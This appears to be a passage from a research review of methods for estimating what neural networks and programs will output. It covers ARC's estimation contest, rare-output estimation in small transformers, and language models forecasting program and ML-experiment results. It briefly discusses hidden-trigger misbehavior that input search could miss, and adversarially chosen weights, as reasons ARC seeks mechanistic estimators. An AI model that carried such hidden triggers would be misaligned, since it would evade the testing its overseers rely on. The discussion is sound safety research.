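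Contestants found several ways to improve sampling. In these networks, doubling the input doubles every output, so a contestant can average over the input's length exactly and use the runs only to cover different directions. Several teams independently chose the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions. One entrant, Kellen Heraty, calculated that in the limit of wide networks, this set has 32.9% less expected error than the same number of random directions in opposite pairs. He also proved that no other fixed set of this size, with non-negative weights on its points, could reduce the error by more than a further 0.024%.

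The best samplers also analyze the weights. A quick analytic pass can find neurons that are almost always off, which the sampler can skip, and neurons that are almost always on, whose effect is linear and easy to calculate. One team reduced its error by 17.6% by using an analytic estimate of the averages at layer 9 to correct its sampled estimate of the final layer. In Phase 1, analysis was useful mostly for making sampling more efficient.

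Contestants who tried both approaches scored much better with sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes an entry that began as an analytic estimator and ended as a sampler that scored 23 times better. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* reports a score of about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for a purely mechanistic entry and 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ for a sampling entry. On 30 new networks, the mechanistic entry had 77% less error than ARC's method, third-order cumulant propagation, but about eight times as much error as sampling with the evenly spread directions.

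These accounts come from a selected group. One contestant counted 864 of the 1,405 graded submissions as scoring better than his own, nearly all of them undocumented. The top two entries on the public leaderboard had errors far lower than any published method could explain, and both entries disappeared when the organisers rescored the submissions.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. The ratio of layers to width fell by a factor of eight, so the conjectured error of the third-order method fell by a factor of about 500. This time the analytic methods won easily. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, described a third-order estimator that ranked tenth on the public leaderboard on 10 September. It scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, more than 200 times lower than the score of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for pure sampling.

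The published third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget on these networks. 504aldo reduced this to about a quarter of the budget, partly by compressing the contributions of earlier layers. The accuracy came mainly from the higher cumulants:

| Statistics tracked | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Means and covariances | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Also third-order cumulants | 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Also an approximation to part of the fourth order | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ |

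The fourth-order approximation uses one number per layer that 504aldo fitted on eight public networks, so results like this are not derived from the weights alone. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered a separate prize for the method that most improves its understanding. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants.

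Sampling can still improve a weaker analytic estimate. *Complementary errors beat either branch* describes a Phase 2 entry that gave 75% weight to covariance propagation and 25% to sampling. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.04, and combining them improved the score by about 25%.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October. The scores above come from the public leaderboard, but the prizes depend on a rerun of each team's chosen entry on networks that nobody has seen, because contestants could have tuned their programs to the public ones. The new networks also have random weights, so the rerun won't test the programs on other kinds of network.

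### A conjecture about always beating sampling

ARC hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" in the matching sampling principle with a formal requirement that the estimator do slightly better than sampling. The mean squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which requires only a logarithmic speedup over sampling.

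Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture that counts how much of the data an estimator reads. ARC checked the counterexample in the proof language Lean. The main version of the conjecture, which counts computation, is very likely false as well.

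ARC found estimators with a finite total for several problems, such as estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random list of logical conditions. But quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which isn't mechanistic, often has a finite total too, so the test would not have distinguished mechanistic methods from sampling even if the conjecture had been true. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires estimators to match sampling, not beat it. Hilton and colleagues say the result slightly lowers their confidence in that principle and lowers their hope of replacing it with something simple and formal by more.

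### Rare outputs of trained language models

In *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested estimators on small trained transformer language models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate the probability that a model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) would be a particular one, given inputs drawn from a formally specified distribution. They chose tokens for which this probability was too small to measure by ordinary sampling within the compute allowed.

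One group of methods used importance sampling. These methods search for inputs that make the rare output more likely, sample them more often than they naturally occur, and reduce the weight of each hit to compensate. For example, if a method samples a certain kind of input 1,000 times as often as it naturally occurs, each hit from that kind counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate will usually be too low if the search misses an important kind of input.

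The other group, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from its internal scores. Suppose the target token's score averages 10 points below the highest score, and this gap has a standard deviation of 2. The token becomes the top choice only when the gap is at least five standard deviations below its mean. If the gap is normally distributed, the probability is about 3 in 10 million. But ordinary inputs provide little evidence about whether the distribution is still normal that far from the mean.

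Both groups beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. So on these trained models, the best approach was to search for inputs that produce the rare output and run the model on them. That is a problem for ARC's purposes, because such a search could miss misbehavior that occurs only on inputs that are very hard to find, as in the program with a secret 128-bit trigger described earlier. Statistical forecasts that extrapolate from the most extreme results in a sample have a similar limitation.

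These tests did not pass cumulants through a whole trained transformer. ARC has reported some progress towards matching sampling on trained two-layer MLPs, but detailed explanations exist only for much smaller networks. Hilton (2026) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into the next one, with 432 parameters, but failed to understand it fully. The random network with width 256 and four hidden layers is much larger, with about 330,000 weights, but an estimator can treat those weights as having no structure.

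### Trained weights and real inputs

Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so an estimator that could be updated after each training step would eventually cover trained networks. He expects the updating to be much harder than the random case. Training creates relationships between weights, and ignoring them could lead to the same kind of error as estimating how often two consecutive numbers are both prime without accounting for the fact that one of them is even.

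Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but finding the structured part probably requires a record of the training. They expect the same difficulty when an adversary chooses the weights, since the estimator would probably need information about how the adversary chose them. The experiments on random networks therefore provide little evidence about how well the estimators would work on a finished model from an unknown source.

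Independent normal inputs are another simplification. Step 1 of cumulant propagation needs the exact cumulants of the input distribution, which are easy to write down in this case. For photographs or text, a developer usually has only a collection of examples. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues used cumulants measured from examples to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Measured cumulants may be good enough for typical performance, but they won't reflect a rare type of input that is missing from the examples.

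### Error bars for a single network

Sampling comes with a standard error, whether the network is random or trained. Cumulant propagation is deterministic, so repeating it gives no estimate of its error. The theorem by Wu and colleagues doesn't supply an error bar either, because it leaves the constants unspecified and averages over all random networks of a given size.

For random networks, a user could build error bars by running the estimator on many networks of the same size whose true averages are known. If 90% of the errors are smaller than 0.001, an interval of ±0.001 should contain the true average for about 90% of new networks of that kind. This reasoning fails for a trained network because it isn't a random draw from the same population.

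The rare-event results also don't test calibration, because Wu and colleagues grouped their cases by true probability, which a user doesn't know. A calibration test would group them by estimate. For example, it would take all the events with an estimated probability of one in a million and average their true probabilities. That average could be much higher than one in a million even when most of the estimates are accurate, because a few of the events may be far more likely than estimated.

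A user might instead compare the third- and fourth-order estimates for the same network and treat a large difference as a warning. Close agreement is less informative, since both estimates could miss the same learned structure. Wu and colleagues also found that adding an order can make the estimate worse for narrow networks. Running the network a few thousand times would show whether the estimate is accurate for common events, but not for the rare ones that ARC cares about most.

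## Experiments on language models predicting what a program will print

A language model can read the source code of almost any program, along with an input, and predict what the program will print. It can therefore forecast far more kinds of computation than cumulant propagation, which works on one kind of network. Exact output is also harder to predict, because it can depend on every step of the run. Recent models are often right about short programs, but they do much better when they reason at length before answering, which usually takes far more compute than running the program. In a study of six models, their stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

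### From short functions to execution traces

In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained neural networks to predict the output of short synthetic programs. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2021 Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write out a program's intermediate values on a "scratchpad", which worked better than predicting the output directly. The 2024 benchmark CRUXEval has 800 machine-generated Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, and one of its two tasks is to give a function's exact output for a given input. *SURGE* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2025) tested 21 models on a broader range of 1,160 problems, including slow algorithms, code with bugs and mathematical proofs for a computer to check.

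Meta's Code World Model (2025), which has 32 billion parameters, applies the scratchpad idea on a large scale. Its training data included recorded runs, or traces, of more than 120 million Python functions. Each trace alternates between a line of code and the values of the variables after that line. If x is 3 and the next line is y = x + 1, the model learns to write that line, followed by the new value, y = 4. To predict a program's output, the model writes such a trace until the program ends.

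Training on execution traces makes models much better at predicting a program's output. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's comparison of smaller versions with 8 billion parameters, in which adding Python traces raised accuracy on CRUXEval outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. Training on outputs alone seems to help less. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), it raised the accuracy of another model of that size, Llama 3.1 8B, from 37.8% to 49.3%. But in Meta's comparison, the traces made almost no difference to the share of real software problems the model could fix (18.6% without traces, 18.4% with).

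Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, studied the errors of the full-size model, which answered 85.0% of CRUXEval's output questions correctly. Text strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. Rahmani attributes this to language models reading text in tokens, chunks of one or more characters. For example, the separator "-." is a single token on its own, but that token does not appear when the model reads "a-.-.b", so the model can fail to find the separator there.

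A test with nested functions supports this explanation. The model correctly predicted the output of all 70 programs that applied five functions in a row to data other than strings, such as numbers and lists. With string functions, it was right on only 25% of such programs, although it was right about 95% of the time on each function alone. If the errors were independent, it would be right on about 78% of the programs with five string functions. Each function probably produces a string that is harder for the model to read.

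Long runs cause other errors. On HumanEval, another set of short programs, 4.1% of traces reached the limit of 8,000 tokens before the program ended. Rahmani also gave the model programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, usually because it wrote down a line that wasn't the next one in the program. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model updated the values reliably enough to be right 90% of the time after 128 shuffles.

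### Longer runs and intermediate states

Chen and colleagues tested general-purpose models on larger programs, most of them solutions to hard programming-contest problems. Their benchmark has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each case has one program and two inputs, one of which makes the program run for longer, and asks four questions:

- What does the program print for the shorter run?
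- What does it print for the longer run?
- What values do certain variables have partway through a loop in the longer run?
- What values do they have just after that loop ends?

In one case, the program reads a string of zeros and ones and adds up a count as it goes. The shorter input has 5 characters. The longer one has 1,002, and the program prints 251502 for it. The models couldn't run code or use other tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the seven settings, which come from four model families. "Off" means reasoning was turned off, except for GPT-5.6 Sol, where it means the lowest available level.

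| Model and reasoning | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
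| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reasoning made the largest difference. Over all four questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 74.8% of the time with high reasoning and 25.2% with reasoning off. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 63.8% and 8.6%. The companies define these settings differently and may allow different amounts of compute, so differences between models are harder to interpret than differences between settings of the same model.

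Accuracy also fell on longer runs. Across all settings, accuracy on the Python programs was 15.9 percentage points lower for the longer input, with a 95% interval of 12 to 20 points. But Chen and colleagues warn that this does not isolate the effect of run length, because a longer input can also send the program down different branches, involve larger numbers or produce a longer answer. When they compared cases within each type of question, doubling the number of steps raised the odds of an error by an estimated 5%, with an interval that included no effect.

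The questions about variables also differ from the others in using a modified program and requiring several correct values in a fixed format. Still, in the example above, the number the program prints is one of the three values requested after the loop, and a model that had tracked every variable would have all three. The lower scores on this question therefore suggest that models sometimes find the right output without following the whole computation.

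One group of 30 cases was almost impossible for every model. All 30 used the same library routine for solving network flow problems, each with a different network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, and the other six settings answered none correctly. A single routine can't represent library code in general, but these results show that an average over many contest programs gives little idea of how a model will do on a particular program.

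### Simulation or familiar patterns

A model can reach the right output by working through each step, finding a formula that skips the steps, recognising a well-known algorithm, or guessing. Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy alone doesn't show which of these happened.

With high reasoning, switching from the shorter to the longer of two paired inputs turned 339 right answers on Python programs into wrong ones, and only 26 wrong answers into right ones. With reasoning off, the counts were 189 and 121. A model that could follow the longer run correctly should rarely fail on the shorter one, so many of the right answers without reasoning were probably guesses. Guessing works fairly often if the program prints a single word such as "Yes" or "No".

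Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested this more directly by changing the programming language. They asked 11 models to predict the final values of all variables in programs written in a small version of C, and gave them formal rules for what each symbol does. One variant swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + meant subtraction and − meant addition. Another replaced the usual symbols with ones from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script.

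On short programs written by people, most models did much worse when the meanings were swapped. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 100% to 41%, and a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters fell from 93% to 21%. The exception was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell only from 100% to 97%. Most models did better with the unfamiliar symbols than with the swapped meanings, with o3-mini scoring 84% and the DeepSeek model 72%. Misreading the rules probably doesn't explain the drops, because most models could match individual rules to plain English descriptions almost perfectly.

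The swap shows that models often follow habit instead of the stated rules, but it doesn't show that they were guessing. A model could work through every step carefully and still add at every plus sign. The results with new symbols are better evidence about guessing, and they suggest that the stronger models can follow a computation even when its notation is entirely unfamiliar, though less reliably.

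Unfamiliar programs reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar symbols did. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used randomly generated programs and programs translated from contest solutions. With the ordinary meanings and no rules supplied, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 91% of the translated programs and 73% of the random ones. GPT-5-mini fell from 94% to 57%, and QwQ 32B, an open model from Alibaba, from 82% to 16%. Some of this drop may be due to size, since a typical random program had 794 lines, compared with 106 for a translated one. The number of steps can't explain much of it, because a typical run took 180 steps for translated programs and 190 for random ones.

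A forecaster can save compute only by skipping steps, so it is acceptable for it to rely on recognising patterns. This becomes a problem when a user moves to a different kind of code, such as from ordinary programs to machine-generated ones.

### What a prediction costs

The 1,002 passes through the loop in the example should take an ordinary computer less than a millisecond. Chen and colleagues gave each high-reasoning request a one-hour time limit. They had no record of how many tokens the models used, so how much computation the models used can only be estimated.

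A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model the size of Code World Model needs about 64 billion operations to write one token. A simple line of Python takes a few thousand processor instructions at most. Writing a trace therefore takes millions of times as much computation as running the same lines. The ratio doesn't improve for longer runs, because the trace grows with the run. For any program made of simple steps, a forecaster that writes a trace uses more computation than the program itself, even ignoring the computation used in training. It could use less only if single lines required an enormous amount of computation, such as multiplying very large matrices.

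A forecaster that skips steps has a better chance of using less computation than the program it predicts. Beck and colleagues trained models to imitate a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its variables. These "neural debuggers" can jump over a function call or straight to a chosen line. The version with 32 billion parameters predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for the main types of jump, and scored 83.2% on CRUXEval output prediction.

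The break-even point also depends on prices. Suppose a reasoning model uses 10,000 tokens for an answer, at $10 per million tokens. The prediction costs 10 cents. If an hour on one processor core costs 4 cents, the same money would pay for two and a half hours of running the program. At these prices, predicting the output costs more than running the program for nearly every program in these benchmarks, but it could save money on a program that runs for a day.

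Lyu and colleagues give slow programs as one of the main reasons for wanting predictions, but results on such programs have been discouraging so far. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 96 out of 100 on the Python programs in the benchmark's basic multi-language group when it reasoned step by step, but only 40.7 on the time-consuming algorithms, even though some of those problems allow partial credit. Newer models would probably do better on both, but users would still need high accuracy on the programs that are hardest to predict.

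The other reasons apply even when running the program would take little compute. Untrusted code may be dangerous to run. However, an isolated test machine often solves that problem, and someone who writes malicious code could also write it to mislead a model. Some programs need software or hardware that the user doesn't have. Neural debuggers can also work backwards from an output to a possible input, which ordinary execution can't do directly.

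*DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model can write tests for new software when it has only a description of what the program should do. The model can write the program and run it, or write an informal outline and predict the output by reasoning through it. The paper compares the two methods using GPT-4 Turbo, an older model. When the generated program was correct, running it gave the right output every time, while reasoning through the outline did so 86.7% of the time. When the program had errors, running it gave the right output only 39.4% of the time.

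Running the generated code gave the right answer on 74.3% of all the problems, and simulation alone did so on 69.1%. A vote combining the two reached 81.6%, because they tended to fail on different problems. Simulation would have added nothing if a correct program had been available to run.

### Confidence in predicted outputs

Most of these benchmarks measure only accuracy, not calibration. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Open the Oyster*, asked six models to give the probability that each predicted output was correct. They corrected these probabilities with Platt scaling, which replaces a stated probability p with 1/(1 + e^−(Ap + B)). They fitted A and B to four fifths of the cases, applied the result to the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had covered every case.

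The table shows Brier scores on CRUXEval outputs. The last column is the approximate score for always stating the model's overall accuracy, calculated from the figures Wang and colleagues report after correction.

| Model | Before correction | After correction | Always the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.477 | 0.246 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.420 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.218 |
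| Qwen3-32B | 0.317 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.257 | 0.202 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.021 |

Before correction, five of the six models scored worse than 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast, and were badly overconfident. Correction removed most of the overconfidence, but the corrected forecasts were only about 1% to 11% better than always forecasting the base rate, so they had very little resolution. DeepSeek-Reasoner's score looks excellent mainly because the model was right about 98% of the time, and its confidence did little to identify the 2% it got wrong.

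The results were even weaker on REval, a benchmark of questions about runs of 154 other functions. On its output questions, no model's corrected forecasts beat the base rate by more than 3%, and some did slightly worse than the base rate.

Wang and colleagues also report a nonstandard version of expected calibration error, which averages the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1) in each individual case. This rewards overconfidence. A forecaster that is right 70% of the time scores 0.42 by always stating 70%, but 0.30 by always stating 100%, and lower is better. This explains how correction could worsen DeepSeek-Chat's score on this measure (from 0.337 to 0.418) while clearly improving its Brier score.

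Asking again sometimes gave more informative probabilities. In one version, Wang and colleagues told the model to imagine that its answer was wrong and then reconsider its confidence. In another, a fresh copy of the model judged the answer without seeing the earlier conversation. After correction, DeepSeek-Reasoner's forecasts beat the base rate by 27% with the first method and 28% with the second, up from about 11% originally. However, the model made fewer than 20 mistakes on the 800 functions, so these percentages are uncertain. Asking again also adds computation to a prediction that already takes more computation than running the function.

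Other studies instead measure a model's confidence that code it wrote does what someone asked for, which running the program once may not settle. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) explains that when confidence is a poor guide to correctness, Platt scaling can move every probability towards the base rate, so the usual calibration error falls almost to zero even though the forecasts are no more informative.

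In *When to Answer and When to Defer*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) found that, for programs written by the model CodeLlama-7B, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.108 to 0.062 but worsened the Brier score from 0.220 to 0.248. Giving extra weight to wrong answers when fitting the curve improved both, to 0.045 and 0.172.

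## Experiments on predicting machine-learning results before running them

Training a machine-learning model can take hours, but a language model can read the training program and forecast its result in seconds. Forecasting is therefore more likely to save computation here than it is for short programs. It is most useful to AI research agents, which are language models that write training programs, run them and revise them based on the results. These agents can write far more programs than they have time to run. Most of the experiments below use MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle competitions in which an agent's entry can be ranked against those of human competitors.

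Forecasters can often predict which programs will crash, but they are much worse at predicting which working program will score best. An agent that picks the program with the highest forecast score will usually overestimate that program's score.

### A model trained on half a million runs

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on 497,056 logged runs of programs that agents wrote for 17 MLE-bench tasks. Of these runs, 41% finished cleanly, 52% crashed and 7% ran out of time. The model receives the program, a list of installed software, a summary of the data and the time limit. It predicts the type of error (if any), the text the program will print, and the validation score, which the program calculates on data held back from training.

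On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, the predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning turned on. Another language model judged the matches. It counted two crash reports as a match if they pointed to the same fix, and two successful runs as a match if their scores were within 15% of each other. It agreed with human labels in 96.7% of 120 test cases.

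Some of this success comes from familiarity with the tasks. MLE-World predicted the validation score to within 5% for 78.1% of the programs that had one, but a baseline that always gave a typical score from earlier programs for the same task did so for 55.2%. On three tasks absent from the training data, MLE-World's agreement with real output fell to 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek, which was slightly better at predicting the type of error on those tasks.

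MLE-World did best when the answer was visible in the code. It recognised every syntax error, but its predicted output matched for only 46.1% of the programs that timed out or stopped early. A forecaster has to estimate the running time from the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of passes through it to predict a timeout. This weakness matters because each timeout uses up the full time limit. In one set of trials without MLE-World, timeouts were 2.8% of the agent's runs but took half of its running time.

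### Deferral and what the confidence score means

MLE-World's confidence score is the probability it assigns to its predicted type of error, with "no error" counted as a type. At each step, the agent writes four candidate programs, uses the predictions to select or build one, and runs it if the confidence is below a threshold. Otherwise it treats the predicted output as real. Even when confidence is high, the agent runs any program with the best predicted score so far, so no final submission depends on a forecast alone. It never runs a program that MLE-World predicts will time out, so wrong time-out predictions go undetected.

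This form of deferral saved 30% to 40% of the running time. Average results improved for four of the five search methods Ko and colleagues tried and got slightly worse for the fifth, but most of these differences were within the noise. Skipping runs at random would also save time, but for one search method, deferral based on confidence used 19% less running time than deferral based on coin flips, with about the same final result.

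A prediction typically involves reading about 3,400 tokens and writing fewer than 200. This requires about 3 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations, which take a modern GPU well under a second at full speed. Fine-tuning took about 340 GPU-hours. With deferral, the agent used 3.7 to 5.2 fewer hours of running time per trial than the agent without MLE-World. If each of those hours occupies one GPU, the savings equal the GPU time spent on fine-tuning after about 65 to 90 trials. This estimate excludes the half-million logged runs, which a developer who doesn't already have them would need to obtain.

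Ko and colleagues sorted the 1,700 programs into five groups by confidence and found that accuracy rose from each group to the next. This shows that the confidence score ranks predictions well, which is a weaker property than calibration. A forecaster that states 80%, 90% and 99% but is right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time also becomes more accurate as its confidence rises, yet all its probabilities are far too high. Good ranking is enough to set a confidence threshold by trial and error, as Ko and colleagues did, but reading the risk of an error directly from the score requires calibration.

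The confidence score also covers less than the agent needs to know, because a program can run without errors, as predicted, and still get a very different validation score. Among predicted successes with a confidence of at least 0.90, the predicted validation score was more than 5% off in 15.5% of cases. For predicted failures, a threshold of 0.83 gave about the same error rate, counting predictions of the wrong error or cause as mistakes. The same confidence therefore implies a different risk of error for each kind of prediction.

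For predicted successes, the confidence score had little resolution, so low confidence was a poor warning of a wrong score. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 let the agent skip 99.6% of these runs' running time instead of 67.7%, while the error rate rose only from 15.5% to 17.8%. This makes skipping nearly all of these runs attractive.

### Choosing between working programs

Most of MLE-World's immediate benefit came from avoiding crashes. Ko and colleagues took 153 points from recorded searches, generated four candidates at each, and ran all of them. A random choice produced a valid submission 26.1% of the time. Choosing at random among the candidates that MLE-World predicted would work raised this to 41.9%, and raised the average leaderboard percentile from 10.9 to 16.4. Choosing the one with the highest predicted score raised the percentile by only another 0.7 points, with a standard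 error of 0.8.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this harder choice in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*. They collected 895 working programs for 26 tasks and formed 18,438 pairs. Given the code and a written report on the data, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the program with the better test result 61.5% of the time. A rule that favoured the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. In a comparison of different inputs, adding the data report raised accuracy to 61.3%, from 56.7% with only the task description and code.

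An accuracy of 61.5% gives little resolution. If the model had stated 61.5% confidence in every choice, its forecasts would have been calibrated, but its Brier score would have been 0.237, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Its stated confidence actually varied, and its accuracy rose with it. As with MLE-World, this shows only good ranking, though Zheng and colleagues call it calibration. Choosing from longer lists was harder. The model found the best of five programs 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

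Even after both programs were run, the one with the better validation score had the better test result in only 72.2% of pairs. By this measure, the forecasts improved on guessing by about half as much as hours of running the programs would have.

Even weak forecasts can help if they take very little computation. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that writes ten candidates, compares them in pairs, accepts only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.7, and runs the winner. On five scientific tasks, it reached its best result in a sixth of the running time of an agent without forecasts, and the share of human competitors it beat was 6% higher on average.

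### Buying better forecasts with short pilot runs

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, also had models compare candidates in pairs, because early tests showed that language models were unreliable at forecasting the scores themselves. Comparing may be easier because some errors cancel. If a forecaster is ten points too optimistic about every program for a task, it can still rank them correctly. But you can't tell from a ranking how much better the winner is, or whether any of the candidates is worth running.

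They tested the comparisons on 1,000 pairs from earlier searches, leaving out near-ties. The right answer was the candidate that led to the better result after later revisions. Three leading models were right 64.7% to 67.4% of the time, and a combination of them reached 69.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 61.5% above, because the pairs and the definition of the right answer differ.

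Short pilot runs helped much more than combining models. A second version of the forecaster could spend a limited time running simplified versions of the candidates, for example with less data or fewer passes through it:

| Time for pilot runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GPT-5) | 64.7% |
| 5 minutes | 78.5% |
| 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| 4 hours | 84.0% |

The first five minutes provided most of the improvement. But accuracy fell sharply when the pilots left out scheduled changes to the learning rate or simplified the data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training data), because many candidates depended on these details. Researchers who use scaling laws similarly forecast large training runs from small ones.

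Foster and colleagues then used both forecasters in full 24-hour searches on 20 tasks, choosing among 15 candidates at each step. The average score, on a scale where 1 is the best published result, was 0.684 without forecasts, 0.711 with forecasts from reading alone, and 0.729 with forecasts that used five-minute pilots. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748, if the time spent on the other 14 didn't count. Forecasts from reading alone therefore achieved about 40% of the possible gain, and forecasts with pilots about 70%. A run with either forecaster beat a run without one about 59% of the time, but the gains are uncertain because the 95% intervals barely excluded 50%.

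Other researchers have studied the same kind of choice for research ideas, before anyone has written the code. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built the first benchmark for this task and compared language models with human experts. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas with known benchmark results.

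### Forecasting the size of an improvement

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict numerical scores instead of making choices. Three language models proposed and implemented changes to programs for eight MLE-bench tasks. Five models then saw each program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Excluding failed runs left 269 program changes. To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues expressed each score change in units of σ, the standard deviation of the actual score changes on that task.

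The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change 82% of the time. Its R², the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes, was 0.49. R² is closely related to resolution because it is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts would explain after the best straight-line recalibration.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes. For each model, they fitted a line of predicted change against real change, and every slope was below 1. The slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61, so a real improvement of 2σ corresponded to an average predicted improvement of about 1.2σ.

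But this slope doesn't show whether the forecasts are calibrated. A forecaster that always predicts the average change is calibrated, yet its slope is zero. Calibration concerns the reverse question of how large the real change is, on average, when the forecaster predicts a change of 1σ. For straight-line fits, the two slopes multiply to R²:

(predicted change per unit of real change) × (real change per unit of predicted change) = R²

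A calibrated forecaster has a reverse slope of 1, so its slope in the original direction equals R², which is below 1 unless its forecasts are perfect. Dividing R² by the published slopes gives the reverse slopes:

| Forecaster | R² | Predicted change per 1σ of real change | Real change per 1σ of predicted change | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61σ | 0.80σ | 82% |
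| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57σ | 0.72σ | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56σ | 0.68σ | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25σ | 0.72σ | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21σ | 0.62σ | 69% |

All the reverse slopes are below 1, so the forecasts were too extreme. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1σ, the real improvement averaged about 0.8σ. Multiplying its forecasts by 0.8 would roughly calibrate them but leave R² at 0.49.

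These results may not carry over to an agent's own search. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would lower the score, to get a wide spread of outcomes. An agent normally considers only changes it expects to help, and these are probably harder to tell apart. Accuracy also varied between tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81, although each task had only about 34 changes.

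### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an agent writes ten equally good programs, forecasts their scores, and chooses the one with the highest forecast. If the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, the chosen program will score 1.54 points below its forecast on average. This happens even though each forecast is unbiased, because the agent chooses the program whose forecast has the largest error. The expected shortfall is 1.03 points with four candidates, as in MLE-World, and 1.74 with 15, as in the searches by Foster and colleagues.

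This effect is called the optimiser's curse. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer’s Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated some of their figures and confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the candidates' true values move further apart.

Calibration doesn't prevent the curse, because it is an average over all cases with a given forecast, including ones nobody would choose. Suppose typical scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of three points, but the ten programs for each task are equally good. The forecaster starts with the same noisy estimates as before and multiplies each one's distance from the overall average by 3²/(3² + 1²) = 0.9. Its forecasts are now calibrated over all programs. But the forecasts for any one task still differ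 only because of noise, so the highest is too high by 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39 points on average. The forecaster hasn't adjusted for the fact that being the highest of ten is evidence that a forecast is too high.

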